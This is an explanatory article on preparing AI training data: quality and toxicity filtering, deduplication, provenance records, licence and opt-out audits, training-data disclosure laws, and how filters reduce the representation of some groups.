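# Data quality, provenance and bias control in preparing AI training data

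## What trustworthy data preparation involves

Data preparation means collecting, cleaning, labelling and augmenting the data from which an AI system learns. A narrow system, such as one that transcribes speech, may learn from thousands of recordings with hand-typed transcripts. A general language model learns mostly from a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text, mainly from the web, on which developers train the model before they tune it for particular uses. Large corpora contain trillions of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes one at a time. In both cases, errors and gaps in the data tend to carry over into the model.

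*Trustworthy AI* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2021) lists data preparation as the first of five stages at which developers can make a system trustworthy or fail to. The others are algorithm design, development, deployment and management, and a failure at any one can undermine the whole system. The survey, written for practitioners at the Chinese online retailer JD.com, appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2023. Its short section on data covers six practices, three for collecting data and three for processing it before training.

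### Six practices and their aims

During data collection, bias mitigation serves fairness. It consists of debias sampling (choosing which data points to collect or label so as to reduce bias) and debias annotation (choosing suitable people to do the labelling). Explanation collection serves explainability. Annotators record both an answer and the reason for it, so the model can learn to produce both. In a reading-comprehension task, for example, the reason might be the sentence that supports the answer. Data provenance is the record of where each piece of data came from, on what terms, and what developers did to it. Li and colleagues link it to transparency, reproducibility and accountability, and add that it can help protect against data poisoning, the deliberate planting of material that changes how the trained model behaves.

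Preprocessing begins with anomaly detection, which is meant to improve robustness. Software looks for records that do not fit the rest, such as fraudulent entries or planted examples, and developers remove them. According to the survey, detection still works poorly on high-dimensional data such as images. The remaining two practices, anonymisation and differential privacy, protect the people described in the data.

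A table is *k-anonymous* if each record matches at least k − 1 others on every attribute that could help to identify someone, such as age, sex and postcode. This protection is needed because a combination of attributes can single a person out. Li and colleagues cite a finding that 15 demographic attributes made 99% of the people in a dataset unique. However, a k-anonymous table can still reveal sensitive information. If all the matching records list the same illness, an intruder can learn that a person in the group has it without knowing which record is theirs.

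*Epsilon-differential privacy* is a property of a procedure, not of a table. A randomised procedure M has it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Under differential privacy with ε = 0.1, adding or removing one person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%, so the result reveals little about that person. The usual method is to add random noise, and a smaller ε requires more noise.

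### Why a representative dataset can still be unfair

Li and colleagues argue that sampling a dataset to mirror the population that will use the system does not guarantee fairness, because statistical methods and metrics can still favour the majority.

For example, suppose 95% of a speech recogniser's users have a common accent, 5% have a rare one, and the recordings match those shares exactly. Training reduces the average error. Cutting the error rate on the common accent by one percentage point improves that average as much as cutting the rate on the rare accent by 19 points, so a developer who watches only the average will nearly always work on the common accent. The rare accent is at a further disadvantage if the majority speaks more uniformly, since a uniform accent takes fewer examples to learn. In that case, proportional sampling gives the model the least data on the harder accent.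 The survey recommends taking task difficulty into account when developing and evaluating a system. Here, that would mean collecting more of the rare accent than its share and reporting its error rate separately.

Extra recordings are of little use if their transcripts are bad. Debias annotation addresses this by hiring annotators who know the accent. Most people are poor at understanding an accent they rarely hear, so an ordinary annotator will make the most mistakes on the recordings the developer made a special effort to collect. These measures are sensible, but the survey does not say how far to oversample or how to check that an annotator is good enough.

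### What the survey's section leaves out

The section has no heading for label noise (labels that are wrong, rather than labels on which informed people reasonably disagree) or for filtering web-scale corpora. Augmentation, which creates new training examples from existing ones, appears only under algorithm design, as a way to defend against adversarial inputs, guard against overfitting and reduce bias. Resampling and reweighting also appear there, for cases where debiasing the collection "is not sufficient or no longer possible".

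That last condition is normal for a corpus from the web, because nobody commissioned the web or chose its annotators. Li and colleagues discuss large pretrained models at the end of the survey. They warn that most developers who build on such a model cannot audit how it was made and may inherit its biases, and that some models have reproduced private details, such as addresses, from their training text. They do not describe how developers prepare the training data for these models.

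### A present-day pipeline: Dolma 3

Dolma 3 is the pretraining corpus of Olmo 3, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. It is a good worked example because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data, the code and counts for nearly every step. It is also fairly typical, since *FLUX* (2026), which presents a competing pipeline, describes the core design of existing pipelines as "largely homogeneous".

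The developers gathered a pool of 9.31 trillion tokens and drew a training mix of 5.93 trillion from it. Web pages make up 76% of the mix, academic PDFs 14% and code 7%, with the rest from mathematical pages, scientific papers and Wikipedia. Some sources are larger in the mix than in the pool. Code rose from 137 to 409 billion tokens because the developers repeated it, while web text fell from 8.14 to 4.51 trillion.

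For the web pages, the counts that Ettinger and colleagues give run as follows.

| After this step | Documents left (billions) |
|---|---|
| Text extraction | 252.6 |
| Heuristic and language filters | 38.7 |
| Exact deduplication | 12.8 |
| Fuzzy deduplication | 9.8 |
| Substring deduplication | 9.7 |
| Quality selection and mixing | 3.15 |

About one extracted document in eighty reaches the model.

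Text extraction starts with 104 snapshots taken from 2013 to the end of 2024 by Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A parser called Resiliparse strips out the page code and keeps the readable text. Later steps can't recover any text the parser drops. The company Reflection wrote its own parser for its model Beam because, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), open-source parsers often corrupt or lose mathematics and code.

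**Heuristic filters** are cheap rules that check surface features of a document. In Dolma 3, limits on length removed 40% of the original pool, limits on symbols and non-alphabetic text another 22%, and a check for internal repetition 12.5%. Removing pages with blocklisted words in their web addresses took out about 1%. An automatic language identifier then dropped pages that did not appear to be in English. The whole stage cost roughly $11,300 in computing for 252.6 billion documents.

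The rules also remove text worth keeping. Reflection's team applied a standard set of them to technical web text it had chosen to keep, and found they would have removed 80–88% of the tokens. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to thresholds that earlier developers set for general prose. For example, a rule against pages with too few letters, meant to remove garbled text, also removes formulas. The conventional rules kept 32.6% of the paper's documents, and a recalibrated set kept 87.3%. The higher retention rate proves little by itself, because the looser rules also let more junk through to a later, model-based filter. But after that filter, the recalibrated rules still yielded about twice as much text, with similar benchmark scores.

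**Deduplication.** The web contains many copies of the same text, and training on the same text many times brings quickly diminishing returns. Dolma 3 went through three deduplication passes. The pass for exact copies computes a hash, a short fingerprint, for each document and keeps one document per fingerprint. It removed 67% of the data left after filtering.

The fuzzy pass looks for near-copies, such as one article under two different site headers. It represents each document as the set of all its five-token sequences and measures the overlap of two sets A and B by their Jaccard similarity, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. Comparing billions of documents pair by pair is out of the question, so the pipeline uses a shortcut, MinHash. Apply a random hash function to every sequence in a document and keep only the smallest value. The probability that two documents share the same smallest value equals their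 Jaccard similarity J. Ettinger and colleagues computed such values in 26 bands of 11 and treated two documents as candidates if all 11 values agreed in at least one band, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − J^11)^26.

That comes to about 90% for J = 0.8 and about 1% for J = 0.5, a fairly sharp cut-off. A second check then measured similarity within each candidate group more strictly, and the developers kept the most recently crawled copy. Because the corpus was so large, they split it into 32 parts and ran this pass on each separately, so near-copies in different parts could both survive.

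The third pass works inside documents. It finds strings of 500 bytes or more that occur repeatedly, mostly menus and other boilerplate, and deletes the extra copies. It removed 14% of the text but hardly any whole documents.

Some developers find duplicates by comparing meaning instead of wording. This catches pages that share a template and differ only in a few figures, but it produces many false positives. When Li, Zhou and colleagues tested it, the false positive rate was 37.5% even in the highest band of similarity. Requiring several matches before discarding a document reduced the rate to 28%.

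**Quality scoring.** A quality classifier is a small model that scores documents so that developers can keep, or favour, the high-scoring ones. Dolma 3 uses a fastText model, which essentially averages numerical representations of a document's words and feeds the result to a linear classifier. It is fast enough to run on billions of pages. Its training examples determine what it counts as quality. The positive examples were synthetic instruction data, chatbot conversations and answers from ELI5, a collection of questions with plain-language explanations, while the negative examples were ordinary web text. A page can therefore score highly because it resembles a helpful answer, even if it is inaccurate.

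Classifiers of this sort agree surprisingly little with people's judgements. Reflection's team tested two popular ones on a small set of pages labelled by hand, where a score of 0.5 means that the classifier ranks a good page above a bad one no more often than chance. The classifier from the DCLM corpus, whose recipe Dolma 3 largely follows, scored 0.65, and the one from FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational pages, scored 0.52. The team had chosen difficult test pages, and its own classifier scored 0.91 partly because it learned from labels made to the same standard. The training runs are stronger evidence. Models trained using Reflection's classifier instead of DCLM's needed about a quarter less computation to reach the same performance on general web text.

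**Mixing.** A further classifier sorts the pages into 24 topics. Within each topic, the developers rank pages by quality score and divide them into 20 tiers, giving 480 buckets. To choose the share of each topic, they trained many tiny models (30 million parameters each) on different mixtures, fitted a regression to predict test performance from the mixture, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted performance. The chosen mixture heavily favoured science and software. In a check with larger models, performance improved on 41 of 54 tasks and fell on the other 13.

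Within each topic, the developers then discarded the lowest-quality 40% of pages and repeated the rest more often the higher their quality, with up to seven copies of pages in the best tier. In trials with one-billion-parameter models, this beat the usual practice of keeping everything above a single cut-off on question answering, mathematics and code. The pipeline therefore removes the repetition already in the web data, then repeats the pages that the classifier scores highly, which makes the classifier much more important than it would be as a plain filter.

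**Personal data.** The PDFs were also filtered for personal information, a step that Ettinger and colleagues do not describe for the web pages. Language models checked the opening of each file for personal information and identified the type of document. Files containing personal information were kept only if their type is meant for the public, so a conference paper could name its authors and their employers, but a bank statement with the same details was removed. The step removed 4.9% of the files. It deletes whole documents and offers no mathematical guarantee about those that remain, so it differs from both differential privacy and k-anonymity, which requires a table with columns.

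### Where provenance, bias and label errors arise

Provenance is easiest to record at collection, when the web address and any licence terms are at hand, and easy to lose in deduplication. Dolma 3's exact deduplication keeps an arbitrary copy of each text, so the surviving address may belong to a site that copied the text from elsewhere. *OPEN-1B* (2026) combines several public corpora to train a small open model. It relies on the filters of the original releases and does no deduplication of its own, so near-copies shared between DCLM's corpus and FineWeb-Edu remain. A full record of any page in the combined data must also include how the original release processed it.

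Bias can enter at almost every step. The crawl covers some people's writing better than others', the blocklist and language identifier remove pages unevenly, the quality classifier favours text that resembles its positive examples, and the benchmarks used to set the data mix determine which subjects get weight.

Pretraining text needs no labels, but the classifiers that sort it are trained on labelled examples, so label errors can still affect the data. Dolma 3's topic classifier learned from labels produced by other language models. On 20,000 held-out pages, it matched the reference topic 76% of the time, and it found only 57.5% of the pages with adult content. A page assigned to the wrong topic is ranked for quality against pages from that topic, so it may appear several times in training or not at all. Human labelling errors mostly come later, when annotators write and rate the examples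 used to turn a pretrained model into a usable product.

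## Recording where data came from and whether it may be used

A website's owner can change the site's terms or delete a page after a crawler visits. When developers collect the data, they therefore have to save the page's address, the date, the text of any licence, any sign that the owner objects to AI training, and a hash of the content. Each later step in the pipeline adds an entry to this record with the tool, its version and settings, and a hash of the result.

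### One page's record

For an invented article about tomato blight on a gardening society's website, the record might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Page | Full address of the article itself, not just of the site |
| Collected | 14 March 2026, 09:12 UTC, by the developer's own crawler |
| Hash of the raw page | SHA-256, beginning 7c1e |
| Licence | Creative Commons Attribution 4.0; saved copies of the licence text and of the society's copyright notice |
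| Opt-out signals | Saved copy of robots.txt: bars two AI crawlers by name, but not this one. Terms of use: no mention of scraping |
| Text extraction | Parser version 2.3; hash of the output begins b04a |
| Filters | Passed the rules of 2 April |
| Deduplication | Kept; two near-copies on other sites removed, with their addresses and licences listed here |
| Quality and mixing | Score 0.81; topic "home and garden"; three copies in the training mix |

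*Robots.txt* is a file in which a website lists the crawlers (automated visitors) it wants to keep out, and from which pages. If the file names only two companies' crawlers, the website's owner may object only to those companies, or may object to all AI training and not have heard of other crawlers. A developer whose crawler isn't named has to choose a rule for such cases. If the developer saves the file, and not just a yes or no, they can apply a stricter rule later.

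Deduplication reduces several near-copies to one record, so the history of a corpus is a graph with merging branches. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a provenance graph. Suppose the society had copied its article from a newspaper, and the newspaper asks the developer to remove it. The developer can find the surviving text only if its record lists the newspaper's copy among those removed.

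Storage is not much of an obstacle to keeping provenance records. At two kilobytes each, records for the 3.15 billion web pages in Dolma 3's final mix would need about 6 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive.

### What a tamper-evident log can prove

Li and colleagues suggest keeping provenance records on a blockchain, a log copied across many computers in which each block of entries contains a hash of the previous block. Altering an old entry changes its block's hash, which then no longer matches the hash stored in the next block.

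A developer can get most of this protection with fewer resources by hashing every record, hashing the results in pairs, and repeating until a single value remains. If the developer publishes that value on a known date, any later change to a record will produce a value that doesn't match the published one. To prove that one record was among 3.15 billion, the developer needs to supply only 32 hashes, one for each round of pairing.

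Neither method can show that an entry was true when someone wrote it. If software misread the society's footer and entered the wrong licence, the log preserves the mistake. The log also can't reveal a page that the developer trained on but never logged. To rule that out, someone has to compare the declared data with the training run.

### Open-1B: checking a training run against its data

Even when developers publish everything about a model, an outsider usually cannot check its training data by repeating the training and comparing the two models exactly. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of a long sum affects the answer. In standard double precision, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Different chips add in different orders, so the retrained model differs slightly from the original, and the outsider cannot tell whether rounding or undisclosed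 data caused the difference.

The company Gensyn built Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, so that outsiders could check how it was trained. *OPEN-1B* describes software that performs every operation in the same order on every type of hardware. The order of the data is also fixed, because random-number generators with published starting values determine which source supplies the next document and how the documents within each source are shuffled. Gensyn released the dataset, the code, a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) for every 100 steps, and a hash of the model's state at each of the 80,957 steps. An outsider can replay a step on a consumer graphics card or an Apple computer and check whether the resulting hash matches the published one bit for bit.

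If every step matches, the model learned only from the declared data. That is a strong guarantee, since it rules out even the few planted examples a backdoor may need. But it holds only if auditors check the whole run, which is too long to replay on one machine. Checking 1,000 steps at random would give about a 1.2% chance of catching a single altered step. Gensyn's solution is to divide the steps among many independent auditors. They all rely on the company's proprietary arithmetic library, which still has to be taken on trust.

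The method also made training about five times slower than with standard software. Partly for that reason, Gensyn trained Open-1B on only a tenth as many tokens as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable model. Open-1B's average benchmark score was 25.4, against 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B.

The audit does not cover anything that happened before training began, so matching hashes cannot show that the compilers of Open-1B's four source collections filtered them as described, or that the people who wrote the pages agreed to the use. Gensyn describes all four collections as permissively licensed, but it is unclear how reliable such labels are.

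### When the licence is only a label

Permissive licences such as MIT, Apache-2.0 and BSD-3-Clause allow almost any reuse, provided each copy includes the licence text and copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked whether copies met this condition. It traced 124,278 chains, each from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application that uses the model. The datasets and models were on Hugging Face, and the applications were on GitHub.

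For the first part of the audit, the team kept the chains in which all three links were labelled with one of these licences. It then downloaded the files most likely to hold licence information and ran a standard scanner over them. The team counted a licence text as present if the scanner matched at least 90% of it.

| | Number checked | Full licence text | Text and copyright notice |
|---|---|---|---|
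| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 74.2% |

So 96.5% of the datasets had a permissive label but no licence text. Missed files explain little of this, because when the team scanned every file in a sample of 345 datasets, it found only five in which the quicker method had overlooked the licence information completely. A likelier explanation is that the platforms have different conventions. GitHub users usually put a licence file at the top of a project, whereas Hugging Face users name the licence in a page description and often don't include its text. Large organisations did no better than hobbyists. Of 462 datasets and models from 15 of the best-known organisations, seven met both conditions.

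The second part tested whether notices survive reuse. It searched the files of every model linked to the few datasets with complete paperwork for the datasets' copyright notices, ignoring punctuation and capitals. The notice appeared in 16 of 58 dataset-to-model links (28%). This sample is small, and even if the links were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 18% to 40%. They are not independent, because they come from at most 23 datasets. The sample of model-to-application links was much larger, and 121 of 2,104 (5.8%) kept the notice.

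It is less clear how much legal trouble the missing licence texts and notices cause. Jewitt and colleagues argue that reuse without them may fall outside the licence, which would leave the user with no permission at all. Yet an owner who chose "MIT" from a menu plainly meant to allow reuse and seems unlikely to sue. Courts have also not settled whether a trained model is a copy of its data, so a model's developer may not have to include the dataset's notice. Many applications merely contain a line of code that downloads the model when the program runs, so arguably they do not distribute a copy of it. Whatever the legal position, users cannot pass on a notice that does not exist, and a developer who wants proof of permission will seldom find it in the repository.

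Only 7.1% of the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face declare any training dataset. Outsiders cannot trace the data licences for the rest.

Even complete paperwork would leave a problem, because people can license only what they own. Someone who compiles a web corpus can license their selection and code, but a permissive licence on the corpus gives no rights in a newspaper article inside it. To find out whether the article may be used, a developer has to check what the newspaper allowed.

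### How owners say no

Data owners signal in several places whether their data may be used, and these signals rarely agree. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, looked for such signals in CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image addresses with captions, taken from Common Crawl. They used samples of up to 128 million pairs, with English captions only, and scaled some of the results up to the full collection.

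About 2.6% of the images carried a copyright notice in the caption, the picture or the file's metadata, which suggests about 122 million such images in the full collection. Nearly all of these notices were in the metadata, and few images had one in more than one place, so a developer who searches only the captions would miss most of them. Watermarks are more common but harder to find. The researchers labelled 955 images by hand and found watermarks on 11%. The best of four automatic detectors found 59% of the watermarked images, and about half of the images it flagged had no watermark.

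The team also read the terms of service for the 50 web domains that supplied the most images. About 60% of the images from these domains came from sites that prohibit scraping. This figure is rough because CommonPool records the address of the image file but not of the page that displayed it. Nearly half of the images from the 50 domains were on storage or hosting services such as Amazon's, whose terms don't show what a photographer who rents space there would allow. The record above therefore starts with the address of the page.

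Robots.txt files barred OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, from the entire site for about 48% of the images with a usable file. Rules addressed to all crawlers barred them from the entire site for under 4% of the images to which such rules applied. Many site owners evidently accept search engines but object to AI. However, the software that downloads CommonPool's images does not identify itself as an AI crawler by default, so a ban on GPTBot does not affect it.

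Many sites also ban Common Crawl, although it obeys robots.txt and the collection came from its archive. Lee and colleagues suspect that the owners added the ban after the crawl. If so, the original collection followed the rules at the time, but anyone who downloads the images now goes against the owners' current wishes. A dated copy of each robots.txt file would show which came first, but there is no common standard for whether a later refusal should count.

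### What the law requires developers to disclose

Most of this record-keeping is voluntary. The law demands less detail, but some of what it demands must be public.

**The EU's public summary.** The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on, using an official template. It has three parts:

- general information about the provider, the model and the types of data;
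- a list of data sources, covering public and private datasets, material scraped from the web, user data, synthetic data and anything else;
- an account of data processing, including how the provider respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

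Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for published summaries of training content in January 2026. They found four, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that was not presented as one. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The search took place before enforcement began, so it is poor evidence of how these companies behave now.

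The team graded the five documents on up to 242 points. "Transparency" covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and "usefulness" covers whether people can find and understand it.

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
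| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Phi-4's document omitted the section on user data, and its answer to a question about public data was that Microsoft obeys privacy law. Bielik lost marks because its document referred readers to other papers for the list of datasets. These scores mainly measure how well a provider filled in the template. Bria AI trained only on licensed data, for which the template asks for little information, so it could score well with a short document. One researcher scored the documents and another checked the scores. Because they worked from the documents, a false but tidy summary might also have scored well.

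Article 10 of the same Act sets stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must keep track of where their data came from and how they cleaned and labelled it, and must examine it for biases that could harm people. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The resulting record is closer to the full one described above, but providers do not have to publish it. Lawmakers have postponed these duties to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

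Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI offered to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the twelve topics the summary must cover. Developers must name the sources or owners of the datasets, explain how the data serves the system's purpose, and give the types and approximate number of data points. They must state whether they bought or licensed the data and whether it includes protected works, personal information or aggregate consumer information. The other topics are cleaning and other processing, the period of collection, the dates of first use, and synthetic data. The law covers systems released since 2022, including free ones. It sets no penalty, so the state would probably enforce it through its general law on unfair competition.

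These disclosures can be very broad. OpenAI's groups its data into categories such as public material, data from partners and information from users. An illustrator who wants to know whether a model was trained on her drawings may get the name of a dataset to check, but neither law entitles her to a list of works.

Summaries like these also reveal little about why a developer chose the data. A summary for Dolma 3 could truthfully have listed Common Crawl and mentioned "quality filtering" without disclosing that the filter favoured pages resembling chatbot conversations. California asks developers for the purpose of each dataset and of any cleaning, but a sentence on each would probably be enough to comply.

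### The case against disclosure

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, considers even this too much. It sued California in December 2025, arguing that its choice of datasets is a trade secret and that the state would be taking its property without compensation. Such datasets, as Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, quotes the complaint, are "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI also argues that the law is too vague, and that it violates the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak.

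In March 2026 District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He accepted that training data could in theory be a trade secret, but xAI had not shown that its datasets or methods were especially sensitive compared with those of its competitors, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*. The ruling looks right for a summary no more detailed than OpenAI's, which no rival could use to copy its training data. xAI's trade-secret argument would be stronger against a law that required a full list of sources and their proportions, since developers spend heavily on finding good mixtures.

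The free-speech claim depends on which test the courts apply. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) describe three in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*. Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what someone must say, and laws rarely survive it. An intermediate test applies to commercial speech, and requires that the law directly serve a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary. The easiest test applies to factual and uncontroversial disclosures about a product, and most laws pass it.

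California argues for the easiest test, saying that the summaries give customers facts for comparing products. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief from a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports the state on this point. Judge Bernal chose the intermediate test. He thought the disclosures were probably factual and uncontroversial, but the Supreme Court has used the easiest test only in cases about misleading advertising. He also warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later.

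xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where it argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replied that the company had still not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. At the hearing on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand such information ends. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and its decision will settle only whether California may enforce the law against xAI while the case goes on. Until then, xAI has to comply.

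## Sampling and filtering web data

Dolma 3's developers kept about one in eighty of the web documents they extracted. Filtering on this scale will wrongly remove some documents and wrongly keep others.

A filter's errors can be measured by its *precision*, the share of flagged documents that are bad, and its *recall*, the share of bad documents that it flags. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) measured both for Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, on 491 web pages labelled by two experts. Its precision was 0.80 and its recall 0.51, so a fifth of the pages it flagged were not toxic, and it missed about half of the toxic ones. Precision would probably be lower on the open web, where there are far more harmless pages to flag by mistake for each toxic one. Only 2–4% of pages in the web corpora the team examined were toxic, compared with up to a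 third of the test pages.

Many false alarms are pages that discuss harm without promoting it. A page on suicide prevention shares much of its vocabulary with one that encourages self-harm, and a news report may quote a hateful speech at length. Mendu and colleagues trained their own classifier to distinguish pages that discuss harm from pages that promote it, but most of its false alarms were still pages that only reported on harm.

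Quality classifiers are no substitute for a toxicity filter. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) trained a quality classifier to prefer text like that of OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from popular Reddit posts. It kept 55% of all sentences in their sample but 69.3% of those that blocklists or toxicity classifiers had marked as harmful, so harmful sentences made up a larger share of the corpus after filtering.

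### How a filter shrinks a group's share

Overall error rates can hide large differences between groups of writers. Suppose a group writes 1% of a million documents, and each of two successive filters keeps only 20% of the group's remaining documents but 40% of everyone else's.

| | Group's documents | Other documents | Group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1.00% |
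| After the first filter | 2,000 | 396,000 | 0.50% |
| After the second filter | 400 | 158,400 | 0.25% |

The first filter keeps 39.8% of all documents, so a developer who watches only the total will notice nothing odd. In general, if a group's share is s, and a filter keeps a fraction g of its documents and a fraction h of the others, the new share s′ satisfies

s′ / (1 − s′) = (g / h) × s / (1 − s).

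The ratios multiply across successive filters. If five filters each keep the group's documents 13% less often than other people's, together they will also halve the group's share, even though each filter looks nearly harmless by itself.

These retention rates do not show whether the filter is at fault. Suppose half of the other writers' documents are good, and the filter keeps 70% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, which gives the 40% above. The filter might apply the same rates to the group's documents and keep only 20% of them because just a sixth are good. Or half of the group's documents might be good, and the filter might keep only 30% of those and 10% of the rest. A developer can tell these cases apart only by having people judge samples from each group and calculating both error rates separately. A random sample of 1,000 documents would contain about ten by the group, so the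 developer needs a way to find the group's documents and sample them directly.

### African American Language in twelve corpora

Text in a particular variety of English is hard to find in web data, as research on African American Language shows. Many African Americans speak this variety, which has its own consistent grammar. For example, speakers may leave out "is" or use "be" for habitual actions. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched for African American Language in 12 open pretraining corpora, using a classifier that earlier researchers had built from tweets.

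The share of flagged documents was highest in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered corpus, at 0.18%, and lowest in FineWeb-Edu, at 0.0009%, or one document in about 110,000. FineWeb-Edu's compilers selected educational pages from FineWeb, so a low share is unsurprising, but it is still a steep drop from FineWeb's share of about 0.03%.

C4, an older corpus, allows a cleaner comparison because it exists both with and without blocklist filtering. Based on counts from Deas and colleagues, the blocklist removed 37% of the documents flagged as African American Language and about 8% of the rest.

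Three native speakers then checked 1,054 of the flagged texts from C4 and found features of the language in fewer than half. The classifier did worst where it gave the highest probabilities. The native speakers confirmed 44.7% of texts it scored between 0.5 and 0.6, but only 23.0% of those above 0.9. Many of the texts they did not confirm were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The true share in C4 may therefore be less than half the reported one, unless the classifier also missed many genuine texts. The errors also make the comparison between corpora harder to interpret, because a filter should remove lists of search terms.

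The same weakness affects the study's test of 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality. On texts from RedPajama-v2, 13 of the 16 were more likely to remove African American Language than White Mainstream English, the variety typical of Wikipedia. But the researchers used texts that the classifier had scored at 0.8 or above, and in C4 the native speakers confirmed less than a third of such texts. The direction of the result fits earlier research on toxicity classifiers, though its size is much less certain.

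Loosening the filters would not necessarily help. The native speakers judged that 51% of the texts in which they found features of the language in C4's filtered version were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some were companies' social media posts imitating the style. About 12% of the flagged documents shared passages with hip-hop lyrics, which are a poor guide to how people talk. Most of the 16 filters scored transcripts of ordinary conversation above tweets and lyrics, but few such transcripts are online. A developer who wants a model to understand everyday African American speech probably has to collect recordings or transcripts from consenting speakers, which is a form of debias sampling.

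### Whose names and identities filters remove

Filters can also affect how often a corpus mentions a group, regardless of who wrote the text. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited four filters on English sentences from Common Crawl. One, the blocklist of sexual terms used for C4, flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people (people who are not transgender).

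The paper's abstract describes over-flagging across systems, but the other three filters did not flag the transgender mentions more often than the cisgender ones. A list of slurs flagged 3.5% of the transgender mentions and 5.7% of the cisgender ones. The toxicity classifier from the first Dolma corpus flagged 20.5% and 23.0%, respectively. HateBERT, a classifier trained on abusive Reddit posts, flagged 0.1% of each.

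Even the blocklist's gap is hard to interpret, because the team calculated these rates only on sentences that at least one filter had flagged. In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 sentences about each group, filters might flag ten transgender mentions, eight of them because of the blocklist, and 100 cisgender mentions, 50 of them because of the blocklist. The paper's method would give blocklist rates of 80% and 50%, even though the blocklist had flagged a smaller share of all the transgender mentions (0.8%) than of all the cisgender ones (5%). The true gap may well run in the same direction as the published one, since a list of sexual words will catch many harmless discussions of gender, but we can't tell from these data.

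The team also had two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decide whether to remove them. The students would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. This figure cannot be generalized to all flagged web text, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which automated systems disagreed. Two readers also cannot represent the range of opinion on what counts as harmful.

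Stranisci and Hardmeier's earlier experiment avoids the denominator problem because they counted all mentions of named people in their sample, flagged or not. Four of the experiment's seven filters removed the following shares of those mentions.

| Filter | Western men | Western women |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of sexual terms | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as model | 15.1% | 12.7% |
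| Quality classifier, OpenWebText as model | 44.6% | 33.1% |

The filters aimed at harmful text removed mentions of women more often, while the quality classifiers removed mentions of men more often. The same pattern held for people from formerly colonised countries. The paper concludes that filtering harms the representation of women, discounting the quality classifiers because they do not target harmful content. But every removal affects representation, whatever its purpose, and the quality classifiers removed far more mentions. If the blocklist and the OpenWebText classifier acted independently, running both would raise women's share of the mentions of Westerners from about 21% to 24%. Developers have to measure the whole pipeline because its overall effect may be the opposite of a single filter's.

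### Can rebalancing repair the damage?

If a group's share has fallen, a developer can raise it again by repeating the group's documents or discarding documents from outside the group. In the invented example, using each of the 400 surviving documents four times would bring the share back to 1%. The model would still be trained on only 400 different documents from the group, and these would be the ones that happened to pass the filters.

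Rebalancing also corrects some biases better than others. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, distinguished two:

- *Representation bias* is the gap between a group's share of the data and a target share. If 80% of the people in a set of images are men and the target is 50%, the bias is 0.3.
- *Association bias* is the gap in how often a label goes with one group and with everyone else: |P(label | group) − P(label | not group)|. If 3% of the images of men show pilots and 1% of the images of women do, the bias for "pilot" is 0.02.

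With several groups or labels, the measure is the largest such gap.

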